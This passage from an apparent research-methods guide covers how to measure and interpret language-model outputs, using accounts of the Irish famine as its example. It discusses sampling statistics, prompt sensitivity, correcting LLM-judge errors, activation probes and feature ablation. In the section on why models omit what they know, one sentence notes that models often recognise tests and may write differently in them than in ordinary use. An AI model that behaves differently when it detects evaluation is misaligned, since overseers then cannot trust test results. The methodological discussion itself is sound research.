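Here m is the number of texts per wording and ρ is the correlation between texts from the same wording, where ρ is 0 if the wording makes no difference and 1 if it decides the answer. With ρ at 0.3, the 100 texts give as much information as 100/3.7, or about 27, independent texts, and the interval widens to between 13% and 47%. A correlation of 0.3 is large, since it means the underlying share varies between wordings with a standard deviation of about 25 percentage points.

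A better way to narrow the interval is to use more wordings, with fewer texts from each. Generating 100 texts from each of the ten wordings, 1,000 in all, raises the effective sample size only from 27 to 33. Generating one text from each of a hundred wordings would give an effective sample size of 100, though the researcher would then need some repeats to estimate how much of the variation is chance. Going back to one wording would also narrow the interval, but it would then describe only that wording.

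### When nothing turns up

If none of the 100 texts denies that the famine happened, the true rate of denial may still be as high as about 3%. A model that denied it 3% of the time would produce 100 texts with no denials about once in 20 attempts, since 0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. In general, the upper limit after n texts with no denials is about 3/n. If the 100 texts came from ten wordings with the same correlation as before, they are equivalent to about 27 independent texts, and the limit is closer to 3/27, or 11%.

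A researcher has to generate about 3,000 texts to have a 95% chance of seeing an output that occurs once in 1,000. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate such rates with fewer samples by working in stages. They start with random prompts, keep those that produce the most extreme responses, generate variations on them, and repeat. If a tenth of the responses pass the threshold at each of three stages, the estimated rate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 1,000. They estimated the rates of extremely long and repetitive responses with as few as 200 evaluations.

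The method needs a graded score, which is easy to assign for length but much harder for something like famine denial. The estimate also holds only for a stated set of prompts. Eshra and colleagues built their set from another model's vocabulary, and they warn that the results don't show how often the behavior occurs in real use. The same limit applies to the 30 famine accounts, because a figure of "30%" depends on the prompts the researcher happened to write as well as on the model.

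### How much wording matters

Early studies suggested that wording could overturn almost any result. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) changed only the layout of prompts, such as the capital letters, spacing and punctuation around "Passage:" and "Answer:". In the most extreme case, the accuracy of Meta's LLaMA-2-13B on one task varied by 76 percentage points. The median gap between the best and worst of ten layouts was 7.5 points. A layout that suited one model often didn't suit another, so the choice of layout could determine which model scored higher. Sclar and colleagues therefore recommend reporting a range instead of a single score.

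Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of wording in *State of What Art?*, using 20 models, 39 tasks and some 5,000 paraphrased instructions. Changing "excludes" to "lacks" lowered one model's performance by 28% on average and raised a larger version's by 46%. On one task, a model ranked first with one paraphrase and ninth with another.

Part of the variation between prompt wordings came from the scoring. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested seven models with 12 prompt templates. They first scored the answers with fixed rules and then had a model judge decide whether each answer matched the correct one. On a set of multiple-choice science questions, switching to the judge reduced the standard deviation of Gemma 2's accuracy across templates from 28 points to about half a point. But the switch changed what was scored as well as how, because the fixed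 rule for multiple-choice questions used the probability of each option, while the judge read what the model wrote. The mathematics questions are clearer evidence. Their fixed rules already recognised different ways of writing the same answer, and the results were about as stable as with the judge.

Single answers can change with the wording even when the average is stable. When people marked a sample of the answers, those from the 12 templates were either all right or all wrong on 73% of the questions. On the other 27%, some templates produced right answers and others produced wrong ones. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) found the same pattern in political positions. Rewording the prompt sometimes flipped a smaller model's vote on a single motion, but the models' overall positions stayed the same. A share calculated over many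 subjects is therefore safer to report than a model's view of any one of them.

All of these tests have short answers that are easy to score. Wording can matter more in open-ended writing. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) had 12 models list uses for a plastic bottle, with ten prompts and 100 responses to each. The table shows the percentage of the variation that each source explains.

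| Source | Originality of the ideas | Number of ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 40.9 | 51.3 |
| Prompt | 36.4 | 4.2 |
| Repeats of the same prompt | 10.6 | 33.7 |

Most of the remainder comes from prompts that affect some models more than others. The prompt mattered nearly as much as the model for originality but hardly at all for quantity. The 36.4% figure overstates the effect of harmless rewording, because five of the ten prompts added real instructions, such as taking on a creative persona, and only four made minor changes, such as typing errors or a different order.

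*AlienBench* (2026) comes closer to changing only the wording. It asked models to invent a creature and scored how far the result departed from familiar ones. Mistral Large 4 averaged 5.16 with the original prompt and between 5.27 and 7.97 with five paraphrases. Its average changed more than any other model's, and each average comes from only ten responses. Still, all five paraphrases scored higher, so a test with only the original prompt would have underestimated the model.

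Loaded words are a separate problem because they change what a question implies. *Framing the Narrative* compared pairs of questions that used the terms of opposite political sides. Seven open-weight models switched sides in 24.0% of the pairs when they picked from set answers and in 9.8% when they wrote freely. The rate for free writing ranged from 7.8% to 20.5% depending on the judge, so the uncertainty from the choice of judge is larger than the estimate.

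### Answers that return in other settings

A model may give the same answer 30 times out of 30 and drop it as soon as the setting changes. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, tested for this with 4,442 requests such as "Choose a random popular butterfly". They asked each one 30 times to find the model's favourite answer, then put the same choice into 30 everyday situations, such as picking a butterfly for a birthday invitation. Their score is

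depth = share of direct answers that are the favourite × share of answers in other settings that are the favourite

One model chose the monarch butterfly in 100% of direct answers and 93% of the others, so the depth is 0.93. When asked for a random number, it chose 42 in 73% of direct answers but 13% of the others, so the depth is about 0.09.

Across four models, an average of 52.8% of the requests had a clear favourite, and only a quarter of those favourites survived the change of setting. A habit found with one prompt, then, often doesn't extend to other situations. The other three-quarters aren't necessarily accidents of wording, because asking for a raffle ticket number is slightly different from asking for a random number, and a person might also answer the two differently. For the famine, a researcher could ask for 30 encyclopedia entries and then for 30 other texts, including a museum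 label, a lesson plan and a letter to a newspaper. If the government gets the blame in 90% of the entries and 85% of the other texts, the claim can cover the model's writing about the famine. If the second figure is 20%, the claim should cover only encyclopedia entries.

### Other subjects and other starting points

Results can depend on the choice of subjects as well as the choice of wording. Five hundred articles about 20 British officials are closer to 20 observations than to 500 if the model treats each official consistently. The bootstrap can account for this. The researcher draws 20 officials at random from the list, with repeats allowed, recalculates the result from all of their articles, and repeats the process thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results gives a 95% confidence interval. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which compares human and model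 reviews of scientific papers, uses this method to resample its 82 papers rather than its tens of thousands of pairs of review comments.

A crawl starts from a single subject, and the choice of subject could affect its results. Giordano and Razniewski started ten crawls of ancient Babylon from subjects as different as King Hammurabi, the Akkadian language and the Hanging Gardens. The average overlap between crawls was 33%, the same as for repeats of a single crawl. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 also made almost no difference (32%). But all ten starting points belong to one closely linked topic, so the result does not show that an encyclopedia started from Vannevar Bush would match one started from a Japanese potter.

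The prompt's language mattered far more. The Turkish crawl produced 412 names, while the Italian one had produced 11,759 when the researchers stopped it. Even after translation into English, crawls in different languages shared only 6% of their names, though poor translation explains some of the low overlap.

Well-known subjects were the most stable. The overlap between repeated crawls was 22% for names missing from Wikidata and 51% for the quarter of names with the most Wikidata entries. A crawl is therefore a better guide to what a model writes about famous subjects than to what it writes about the obscure ones that crawls are supposed to discover. Keeping only the names found in each of three runs raised the share with a close match in another set from 58% to 75%. This improves reliability by discarding whatever the model produces only occasionally, so it suits a study of a model's core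 knowledge but not a search for rare facts.

### A model is not a crowd

Enough samples can make an interval very narrow, but that doesn't make it an estimate of what people write or think. Generated text usually varies much less than human text, as in the stories full of lighthouses and characters called Elias.

Later training seems to add much of the sameness. Vo and colleagues tracked one OLMo 3 model and found that it had a clear favourite for 17.8% of the requests at the start of post-training and 51.5% by the end. The favourites that survived a change of setting rose only from 9.8% to 12.6%, so most of the increase came from answers tied to a particular prompt. Repetition also differs between models. In the plastic-bottle study, Gemma 3 27B repeated phrases in 64% of its outputs, while 99.5% of GPT-5.1's ideas had wording that it never reused. The GPT-5.1 figure overstates variety,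 because two differently worded ideas can both be a flowerpot.

Haase and colleagues measure variety of theme by entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of items with theme i. Suppose 100 people write about the famine, and 50 name blight as the main cause, 30 government policy and 20 the landlords. H is then 1.03, as much variety as 2.8 equally common causes would give (e^1.03). If a model names blight 95 times and policy 5 times, H is 0.20, equivalent to 1.2 causes. Both groups have blight as the most common answer, so a study that reported only the most common answer would miss the difference. Any study that uses generated texts in place of human ones needs this comparison, with the same request and the same length.

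### Models that change under the same name

A model's answers can change greatly between versions, as GPT-4's Oscar predictions did between 2023 and 2024. Commercial models' interfaces also reportedly add hidden instructions to prompts or send them to a different model, which is partly why Mizrahi and colleagues left these models out of their main tests.

A researcher can detect such changes by running 20 fixed prompts ten times each on the first and last days of the study. For a share near 30%, this reveals shifts of about 9 points or more. If the share has shifted that much, the researcher shouldn't combine the two halves of the data. Setting the temperature to 0 doesn't protect against a new version, and it doesn't fully remove chance, because the model's computations can vary slightly from run to run.

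### Validating a judge and correcting for its errors

A judge that labels whether each text has a frame can miss the frame or flag it where it is absent. Its sensitivity is the share of texts with the frame that it flags, and its specificity is the share of texts without the frame that it does not flag. To estimate both, people label a sample of the texts without seeing the judge's labels, and the researcher compares the two sets. The overall agreement rate is not enough, because if 10% of the texts have the frame, a judge that never flags anything agrees with people 90% of the time.

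In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) apply a correction that epidemiologists developed for imperfect medical tests:

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the judge flags 14% of 1,000 texts, with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. The estimated share of texts that have the frame is (0.14 + 0.95 − 1)/(0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.09/0.85, or about 10.6%. To check this, if 106 texts have the frame, the judge flags about 95 of them, plus 5% of the other 894, which is about 45 false alarms and 140 flagged texts in total. Almost a third of the flagged texts are false alarms, despite the judge's high sensitivity and specificity. That share would be higher for a rarer frame, because this judge would flag 5% of the texts even if none had the frame.

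The correction is also uncertain, because people label only a sample of the texts. The interval for the uncorrected 14% runs from about 12% to 16%, which excludes the corrected estimate of 10.6%. With human labels for 100 texts that have the frame and 100 that don't, Lee and colleagues' variance formula gives the corrected estimate a margin of plus or minus 5.2 points. Most of that margin comes from uncertainty about the specificity, because nearly nine-tenths of the texts lack the frame and could produce false alarms. Applying their rule to these numbers means labelling about four times as many texts without the frame as with it, which cuts the margin to 4.5 points for the same 200 labels.

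The judge may not be needed at all. If people labelled 200 randomly chosen texts, the margin of error would be about 4.3 points, and no correction would be needed. The judge becomes worthwhile with many more texts, but even with 10,000 the margin only falls to about 3.8 points. When Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on users' votes between pairs of answers, none was accurate enough to beat human labels alone, though one was accurate enough on an easier set.

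The formula assumes that the human labels are correct. That is reasonable when people label whether a text mentions food exports, but much less so when they label whether it blames the government. At least two people should label each text independently. If they often disagree, they need a clearer definition of the label before anyone uses human labels to test a judge.

### When the correction makes things worse

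The correction assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rate on every group of texts. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* makes this assumption, which it lists as a limitation, when it applies error rates from 164 labelled pairs of comments (sensitivity 87.1%, specificity 96.8%) to 65,704 pairs.

The assumption that a judge's error rates stay the same is most likely to fail in comparisons between models. Suppose two models both use a frame in 10% of their texts, but the second writes more dramatically. The judge's sensitivity is 90% for both models, but its specificity is 95% for the first and 90% for the second, so it flags 13.5% and 18% of their texts. If the researcher corrects both figures with the judge's error rates for the first model, the estimates are 10% and 15.3%, even though the models use the frame equally often.

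In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) reports a real case in which using the same judge error rates for two models produced a confident estimate that the better model was worse. The judge, Mistral Large, was assessing answers to biology questions. Its J, defined as sensitivity + specificity − 1, was 0.38 on one model's answers and 0.09 on the other's. J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose flags carry no information. Because the formula divides by J, a small J magnifies the effect of any mismatch in error rates.

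So a researcher who compares models needs separate human labels for each one. The same applies when comparing encyclopedia entries with stories, or an assistant with a vintage model, whose odd prose a judge may misread.

### Rewording the judge's instructions

A judge is a prompted language model, and its prompt has the same weaknesses as any other. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) gave five judge models five versions of each set of instructions. One version asked whether a response was "understandable", and another asked whether it was "clear and easy to comprehend". They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, another chance-corrected score.

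| Comparison | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Judges, same instructions, temperature near 0 | 0.89 |
| People, reworded instructions | 0.80 |
| Judges, reworded instructions | 0.40 |
| Judges, same instructions, temperature 0.7 | 0.39 |

The average for reworded instructions covers a wide range, from 0.69 for judging whether an answer follows from given evidence to 0.26 for judging the general quality of a dialogue. This difference between tasks also explains why Hua and colleagues found judges so stable. Their judge was given the correct answer, while a judge of framing has to interpret words like "favourable". Some of the reworded instructions may also have changed the task, since a text can be understandable without being easy. But people who worked from the same versions agreed far more, so this can't be the main reason for the disagreement.

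The last row of the table matters because many studies leave the temperature at its default. At 0.7, repeating the same instructions produced as much disagreement as rewording them did at a temperature near 0. Subasic and colleagues recommend combining verdicts from several versions of the instructions. Using all five versions costs five times as much as using one, but a selective scheme gave 86% of the benefit for about twice the cost of one.

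Upgrading the judge is risky because the new model may score the same text differently. In one comparison of GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 on the same material, agreement was 0.82 on objective tasks but only 0.25 on the quality of summaries. Researchers who switch judges halfway through a study could mistake a difference between the judges for a finding.

### Why agreement between judges proves little

Using several judges helps if they make different mistakes, but judges with similar training text and post-training may all make the same ones. Kohli tested nine judges from seven model families on 1,000 pairs of sentences. The judges had to say whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither, and the majority view of 100 people served as the correct answer. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.39. By the same formula as for wordings, that makes the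 nine judges equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. The corresponding figure for human annotators was 5.8. When all nine judges gave the same answer, it was right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same quality would almost never have agreed on a wrong answer.

More accurate judges still tend to make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three together provided only as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges, even though they come from different companies. Ten smaller open models provided as much as about 3.5. Combining the two groups added independent evidence but did not always give the most accurate majority vote.

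These tests had answers that researchers could check, but questions about framing often don't, so an error that judges share is harder to notice. If three judges all learned about the famine from the same popular histories, all three may read "the government provided relief works" as neutral, where a specialist would notice that it leaves out how badly the works failed. Their high agreement would then reflect their common sources and wouldn't show that the sentence is neutral. The judges of HistoricalMisinfo often disagreed, which at least showed that some of their judgments could be wrong.

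When a study uses several judges, the unit of analysis should be the text, so ten verdicts on each of 100 texts count as 100 observations, not 1,000. In up to 28% of Hossain and colleagues' comparisons, a difference was statistically significant if they counted every vote separately but not if they counted each item once. Only labels from people, preferably including some who know the subject, can check for a bias that all the judges share.

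### What to publish

Others can repeat a generation probe only if they know exactly what the model received and what happened to its answers. Mizrahi and colleagues point out that even the reports introducing GPT-4, Gemini and LLaMA did not disclose the prompts behind their test scores. A study should publish:

- the full version name of every model, including any date or number in it, the company or software that ran it, and the dates of the runs. "GPT-4" is not enough.
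- every prompt in full, with any system instructions and chat template, and the wordings that the researchers tried and dropped
- the temperature, length limit, reasoning setting and number of samples per prompt
- the rule for choosing subjects, and the complete list
- all the generated texts, including refusals and failures, with the reason for every exclusion. Haase and colleagues, for example, report that they dropped 130 of 12,000 responses because the scoring service timed out.
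- the judge's version, settings and instructions, its verdict on each text, and the human labels with the guidelines that the labellers followed
- the results for each wording, subject and judge separately, as well as the average

For open models, researchers should also keep a copy of the exact files they used. Companies withdraw commercial models, often within a year or two. After that, later researchers can't generate new samples and can only rescore the published texts.

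## Comparing generated text with probabilities and internal activations

Suppose that 1,000 generated accounts of the Irish famine, written from a hundred different prompts, all leave out food exports. The omission doesn't show whether the model never learned about the exports or learned about them but doesn't mention them. More such accounts won't settle this. Asking the model directly often will, but a model can fail to give an answer it has stored. Researchers who can run the model themselves can also examine the probabilities it gives to statements it did not write, and its activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing a text.

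### Why a model may leave out what it has learned

The simplest reason is sampling, since even 1,000 samples will usually miss an answer with a probability of 1 in 10,000 under the model.

Post-training can also lead a model to refuse a request. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Socio-Political Frames in Language Models*, researchers asked five models for texts that evoke a given frame. Vicuna failed to produce a valid text eight times and Yi twice. The failures included blank replies and refusals on ethical grounds. A refusal is not evidence of whether the model has learned the frame.

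Results also depend on the genre requested. Yi's original stories evoked the requested frame in 16 of 20 cases, but the Bible passages it returned did so in only 7 of 20. Someone who had asked only for Bible passages would have concluded that Yi had barely learned these frames.

A model's admission of ignorance can be a convention of the genre it was trained on. In *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression*, Chen, Lian and colleagues (2026) trained a small model only on classical Chinese and found that it used phrases such as "this foolish minister does not know" more often when answering familiar kinds of question (8.3% of answers) than unfamiliar ones (3.5%). Officials in the old texts used these phrases out of politeness before giving a confident answer, and the model copied the habit. Chen and colleagues call the difference suggestive because the figures come from seven stages of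 a single training run.

A model can also use knowledge that it never writes down, as with the forecasts that were too accurate even though the reasoning mentioned no later events. Current models also often recognise tests, so what they write in tests may differ from what they write in ordinary use.

### Scoring rival statements

Likelihood scoring avoids sampling and refusals because the researcher supplies the text. For the famine years, the researcher could write a true statement and a false one:

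> In 1846, Lord John Russell followed Robert Peel as prime minister.

> In 1846, Robert Peel followed Lord John Russell as prime minister.

The researcher runs each statement through the model and adds up the log probabilities of its tokens. If the total is −31 for the true statement and −35 for the false one, the model assigns the true statement e⁴, or about 55, times the probability. Both statements contain the same words, so rare vocabulary can't explain the difference. One name may still be more likely than the other to start a sentence, so the researcher needs many pairs, with the more famous person first in half of the true statements.

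Most competing statements differ in style as well as in truth, so the probability a model gives each one depends partly on how familiar its style is. This is why modern models did worse than chance on some of *Chronologic*'s questions, where the right answer was written in period prose.

The same problem affects Chen and colleagues' test of historical knowledge. They wrote 92 openings about real events in Chinese history, 92 about invented events, and 92 about real people doing invented things, such as the poet Su Shi presenting the art of flying. The average perplexity was 31.3 for real events, 74.7 for invented ones and 132.8 for the mixed ones. Because the complete real openings appeared at most once in the model's training text, they conclude that the model encodes facts.

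But shorter phrases from the openings appeared more often. "Huo Qubing marched from Longxi", from a real event, occurs 40 times in the training text, while "campaign against the Arab Empire", from an invented one, never occurs. The model may just have assigned higher probability to familiar phrases. When Chen and colleagues repeated the test on two small Japanese models, the invented events had lower perplexity than the real ones, but the difference was not significant. Pairs like the one about Peel and Russell would be a stricter test.

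Another option is to show the model a statement, ask whether it is true, and measure the probability of the word "True". Because the scored word is always the same, its style can't affect comparisons between statements, though the style of the statements still can.

### Training a classifier on activations

At each layer, a model represents every token as a long list of numbers, 4,096 of them in Meta's Llama 3 8B. A classifier can learn to predict from these numbers whether a statement or answer is correct. The researcher

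1. collects answers and labels each one right or wrong,
2. runs each question and answer through the model and saves the activations at the last token of one layer,
3. fits a set of weights w and a constant b that best separate right answers from wrong ones, and
4. tests the classifier on questions that it was not trained on.

With h as the saved activations, the usual classifier is

P(right) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

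The method doesn't change the language model, but it needs access to the model's internals. Companies rarely give this access for commercial models, so nearly all the evidence comes from small open models.

### When a model ranks the right answer first but never writes it

The best-known study of this kind is by Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*. They define knowledge as the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones. For one question, the score is

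K = pairs in which the right answer scores higher / all pairs of a right and a wrong answer

A model has perfect knowledge of a fact if K is 1. The definition works with any method of scoring answers, so the researchers could compare scores based on a model's output probabilities with scores from a classifier trained on its activations. If the classifier gives a higher K than every output-based score, they say the model has hidden knowledge.

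One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine with the same number, which makes the question harder. Google's Gemma 2 9B produced two right candidate answers ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses") and four wrong ones ("BMW", "BMW Group", "BMW engines" and "Stellantis"), so there were eight pairs of one right and one wrong answer. Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 76% and "Volvo" about 1%. Ranking the answers by these probabilities put the right answer higher in 3 of the 8 pairs. Ranking them by the probability Gemma gave to "True" when asked to check each answer did so in 5 pairs, and the classifier did so in all 8.

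The full study used about 1,700 questions on people's spouses, product manufacturers, musicians' record labels and book authors. Gemma, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B each generated 1,000 answers per question. A model judge labelled the answers, and the researchers added the right answer if the model had not produced it. They trained the classifier on separate questions, mostly ones the model could answer.

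The classifier had a higher K than the best output-based score for every model and every type of question. Its K was 40% higher on average, so a K of 0.50 from the outputs would correspond to about 0.70 from the classifier. The difference was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama.

For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 generated answers were wrong. Yet for 9% of all questions, the classifier ranked the right answer above every wrong one although the model had never generated it. For 7.2% of all questions, this happened and the model also gave the right answer a probability below 1%. For this kind of fact, failing to generate the right answer in 1,000 samples does not prove that the model lacks the knowledge.

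The 9% may be somewhat too high. In those cases, the right answer was the only candidate the model hadn't written, and some of the wrong ones may have been names it made up. A classifier that merely favoured real people's names over invented ones would sometimes put the right answer first. Adding right answers from other questions as decoys would test this. The definition also requires a model to rank answers correctly for every wording of a question, but the researchers used only one wording per question to save computation.

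### How much of it is hidden?

Later studies suggest that researchers can often reach such knowledge without a classifier. Calderon and colleagues, three of whom also worked on *Inside-Out*, argue that seemingly hidden knowledge may be facts that a model can recall only in the right context. When reasoning models were allowed to think step by step before answering, they recovered 40–65% of the facts that they encoded but could not recall directly. They recovered at most 20% of the facts that they didn't encode, so most of the improvement probably comes from recall rather than guessing.

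Obscure facts are especially hard to recall. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of facts from the least-visited Wikipedia pages and 99.5% from the most-visited. Of the facts it encoded, it could directly recall 63.3% of those from the least-visited pages and 84.6% of those from the most-visited. An account of the famine that leaves out a minor relief official is therefore weaker evidence of missing knowledge than one that leaves out the prime minister.

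Output probabilities can also recover much of what a model doesn't write. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, 2026) gave a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B, 1,200 logic problems and asked whether a conclusion followed from the premises. The model answered yes every time, so it was right on exactly half. They used AUC to measure how well other scores separated valid conclusions from invalid ones. AUC is the chance that a score ranks a random valid conclusion above a random invalid one, and it is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

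| Evidence | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the written answer | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| AUC of the model's preference for "yes" over "no" | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUC of the activation classifier | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |

The smallest model gave "yes" a higher probability than "no" for every conclusion, but the gap was larger for valid ones. Requiring a larger gap before counting the answer as "yes" raised its accuracy from 50% to 81%. The 8B model's written answers were worse than the 4B model's largely because 113 of them contained neither "yes" nor "no". The smallest model's base version already favored "yes", so post-training did not create this tendency.

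A general tendency to say yes can't explain the gap in *Inside-Out*, though, because K compares answers to the same question, and raising all their scores equally leaves their order unchanged. The tasks also differ, since the logic problems supply all the information needed, while Gekhman and colleagues asked for obscure facts from memory. The gap evidently depends a great deal on the model and the task, so 40% is not a general estimate of hidden knowledge in models.

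Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LUMOS*, searched OLMo 2's public training text for names that appear exactly once and wrote four-option questions about them. The 7-billion-parameter model answered 53.6% correctly and the 32-billion-parameter model 68.2%, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. A single mention can be enough for a model to recognise a fact, although some of the correct answers may have been guessable.

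For the 7-billion-parameter model, Ye and colleagues also report a classifier score of 84% for these rare names and conclude that models encode rare facts they fail to express. They note that accuracy and classifier scores are not on the same scale, which weakens the comparison. A classifier can also learn to detect that an answer is wrong when the model does not know the right one. Gekhman and colleagues addressed this problem by ranking all the answers to the same question.

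### What a classifier may be detecting

An activation encodes many features of the text, including its length, subject and wording, and a classifier can use any of them. The standard check is a control task, in which the researcher trains the same classifier on arbitrary labels. If the classifier learns the arbitrary labels nearly as well as the real ones, its success on the real labels is weak evidence of what the model represents.

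A harder test is to compare the classifier with predictions based only on the visible text. Villuri and colleagues had models write conclusions and trained classifiers to predict which were correct. For the 4-billion-parameter model, ten simple features of the visible answer, such as its length and format, gave an AUC of about 0.95 to 0.97, while classifiers trained on activations reached only 0.82 to 0.84. Many of the wrong answers were fragments, so correctness was easy to predict from the text. In the logic problems, where the model answered with one word, a classifier given the conclusion without its premises still reached 0.817. Part of the 0.96 therefore came from how plausible the conclusion sounded.

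As another control, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, used classifiers to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, based on either its own activations or those of a different model that had read the same question. The other model's activations usually worked about as well, because the models were right or wrong together on about 80% of the factual questions. On factual questions where the models differed, a model's own activations had a modest advantage of about 5%, but they had none on mathematics. The classifiers apparently detect largely how hard a question is for models in general.

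A good score doesn't show that a classifier detects truth, either. According to *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025), activations mainly show whether a model is recalling something it learned. When a false answer comes from strong associations, the model can produce it through almost the same internal process as a true one. A classifier could therefore label a popular legend about the famine as true.

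A failure to separate true statements from false ones is also ambiguous, because the wording may be the cause. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) altered true and false statements with typos, odd word order or translation into French and Spanish. Before the changes, both activation classifiers and the probability of "True" separated the simplest statements with an AUC of at least 0.96 for Llama 3.1 8B. Separation got worse as the wording became less like the training text, even though they trained new classifiers on the altered statements. History was among the topics where it worsened more. A researcher who finds that a model can't separate true from false statements in the prose of 1912 should therefore test the same facts in modern English too.

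### Locating a frame

Framing is harder to probe than factual knowledge because it has no single right answer. The frames study focused on the linguist George Lakoff's "strict father" frame, in which authority keeps order through discipline, and his "nurturing parent" frame, in which authority cares and guides.

The researchers first tested whether models could write texts that evoke a given frame. Annotators judged that about 90% of GPT-4's texts evoked the requested frame, compared with 78% for Mistral 7B and 55% for Vicuna. The researchers then tested recognition by asking Llama models to rate how strongly a text evoked each frame, from 0% to 100%. Llama 3 70B rated all 16 strict-father texts and all 20 nurturing-parent texts at 80% or higher for their own frame. The older Llama 2 7B gave 62% of the texts about other frames a rating of at least 80% for the nurturing-parent frame, although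 72% of the texts it wrote had evoked the requested frame. So a model can write texts that evoke a frame and still be poor at recognising it.

To locate the frames, the researchers gave Llama 3 8B the prompt "In the 'strict father' frame, misbehavior is met with", which it completes with "punishment". They replaced the internal representation of the frame's name with random noise, and the model no longer produced that completion. Then they restored the original activations one place at a time. "Punishment" became likely again when they restored the activations at either the last token of the frame's name in the early layers or the last token of the prompt in the later layers.

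The researchers also trained a classifier to tell strict-father texts from others using activations from layer 17. Using five of the layer's 4,096 activation values, it reached an F1 score of 0.94 on held-out texts, and using only one, it reached 0.81. F1 combines precision with the share of cases found, and its maximum is 1. But there were only about 39 texts per group, and a fifth of those were used for testing. The word "father" appeared in every strict-father text, and the researchers acknowledge that the classifier may have relied on words like "punishment".

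The study therefore does not show that the internal feature causes a text's framing. The restoration experiment shows that certain activations influence one predicted word, but the prompt named the frame, which a request for an ordinary account would not do. The researchers never changed the numbers that the classifier used, and they leave strengthening or weakening a frame to future work.

### Switching features off

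A model may not use the information a classifier finds in its activations. The main way to address this objection is to change the activations and see whether the text changes. Liu, Joshi and colleagues did this in *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) for narrativity, or how much a text reads like a story. They rated narrativity from 1 to 5 on three scales: how prominent the characters are, how clearly events follow one another, and how vivid the world is.

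The researchers used sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that represent a model's activations as a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. In Llama 3.1 8B, 1,211 features, or 0.1% of the total, were clearly more active on texts with higher narrativity. The researchers switched off all of these features together and had the model write stories and explanations. The table shows how far the average ratings fell, compared with switching off the same number of random features.

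| Model | Features | Characters | Events | World |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Narrative | 1.53 | 1.20 | 1.03 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Random | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Narrative | 1.86 | 1.40 | 1.27 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Random | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.36 |

In one example, Llama's story about repairing a bicycle began with a rider who swerved into a pothole. Without the features linked to characters, the same prompt produced instructions that began by calling the repair "a task that requires patience".

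The random sets had as many features as the narrative sets, but they weren't matched for how active those features were. Most features in a sparse autoencoder are inactive on any given text, so switching off random ones may have little effect anyway. Two other results are better evidence that the effect is specific. Switching off the narrative features made Llama worse at predicting human-written text, and the loss was greater for more story-like text. Compared with switching off random features, it also lowered accuracy at choosing the right ending for an English story by 6.4 percentage points in Llama and 9.1 in Gemma, with no similar loss on elementary science questions.

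This is good evidence that the features together help cause narrative writing. It doesn't show whether they affect framing in Entman's sense, because a story can blame the British government for the famine or blame nobody and be equally story-like. Many of the features may also respond to surface patterns, since their automatic descriptions mention punctuation and the ends of sentences.

*Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) reports an intervention closer to framing. In its experiments, changing the outputs of certain attention heads, the parts of a model that move information between tokens, shifted the model's political leaning in several languages and under reworded prompts. These activations can therefore influence political leaning, but they may not produce the leaning a model has without intervention, because a large enough change may affect the output by a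 route the model does not normally use.

For the famine, a researcher could take accounts that blame the government and accounts that blame only the blight, and compute the average difference between the model's activations on the two sets. The researcher could then remove that difference from the activations while the model writes new accounts from a neutral prompt. Suppose the share that blames the government drops from 30% to 10%, the dates and death tolls stay the same, and removing random differences of the same size has no effect. The difference would then be part of the reason the model blames the government in response to a neutral prompt.

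### Combining the evidence

The table below applies to a single fact, such as Ireland's food exports. It applies only if the researcher has scored many closely matched pairs of statements and tested the classifier against the controls described above.

| Generated text | Probabilities | Activation classifier | What this supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Includes the fact | Favour the true statement | Favours the true statement | The model almost certainly encodes the fact and can express it. |
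| Leaves it out | Favour the true statement | Favours the true statement | The model probably encodes the fact. Sampling, genre or post-training explains the omission, which the researcher can study as framing. |
| Contradicts it | Favour the true statement | Favours the true statement | The error probably comes from the request or the genre, such as a character in a story who is mistaken. |
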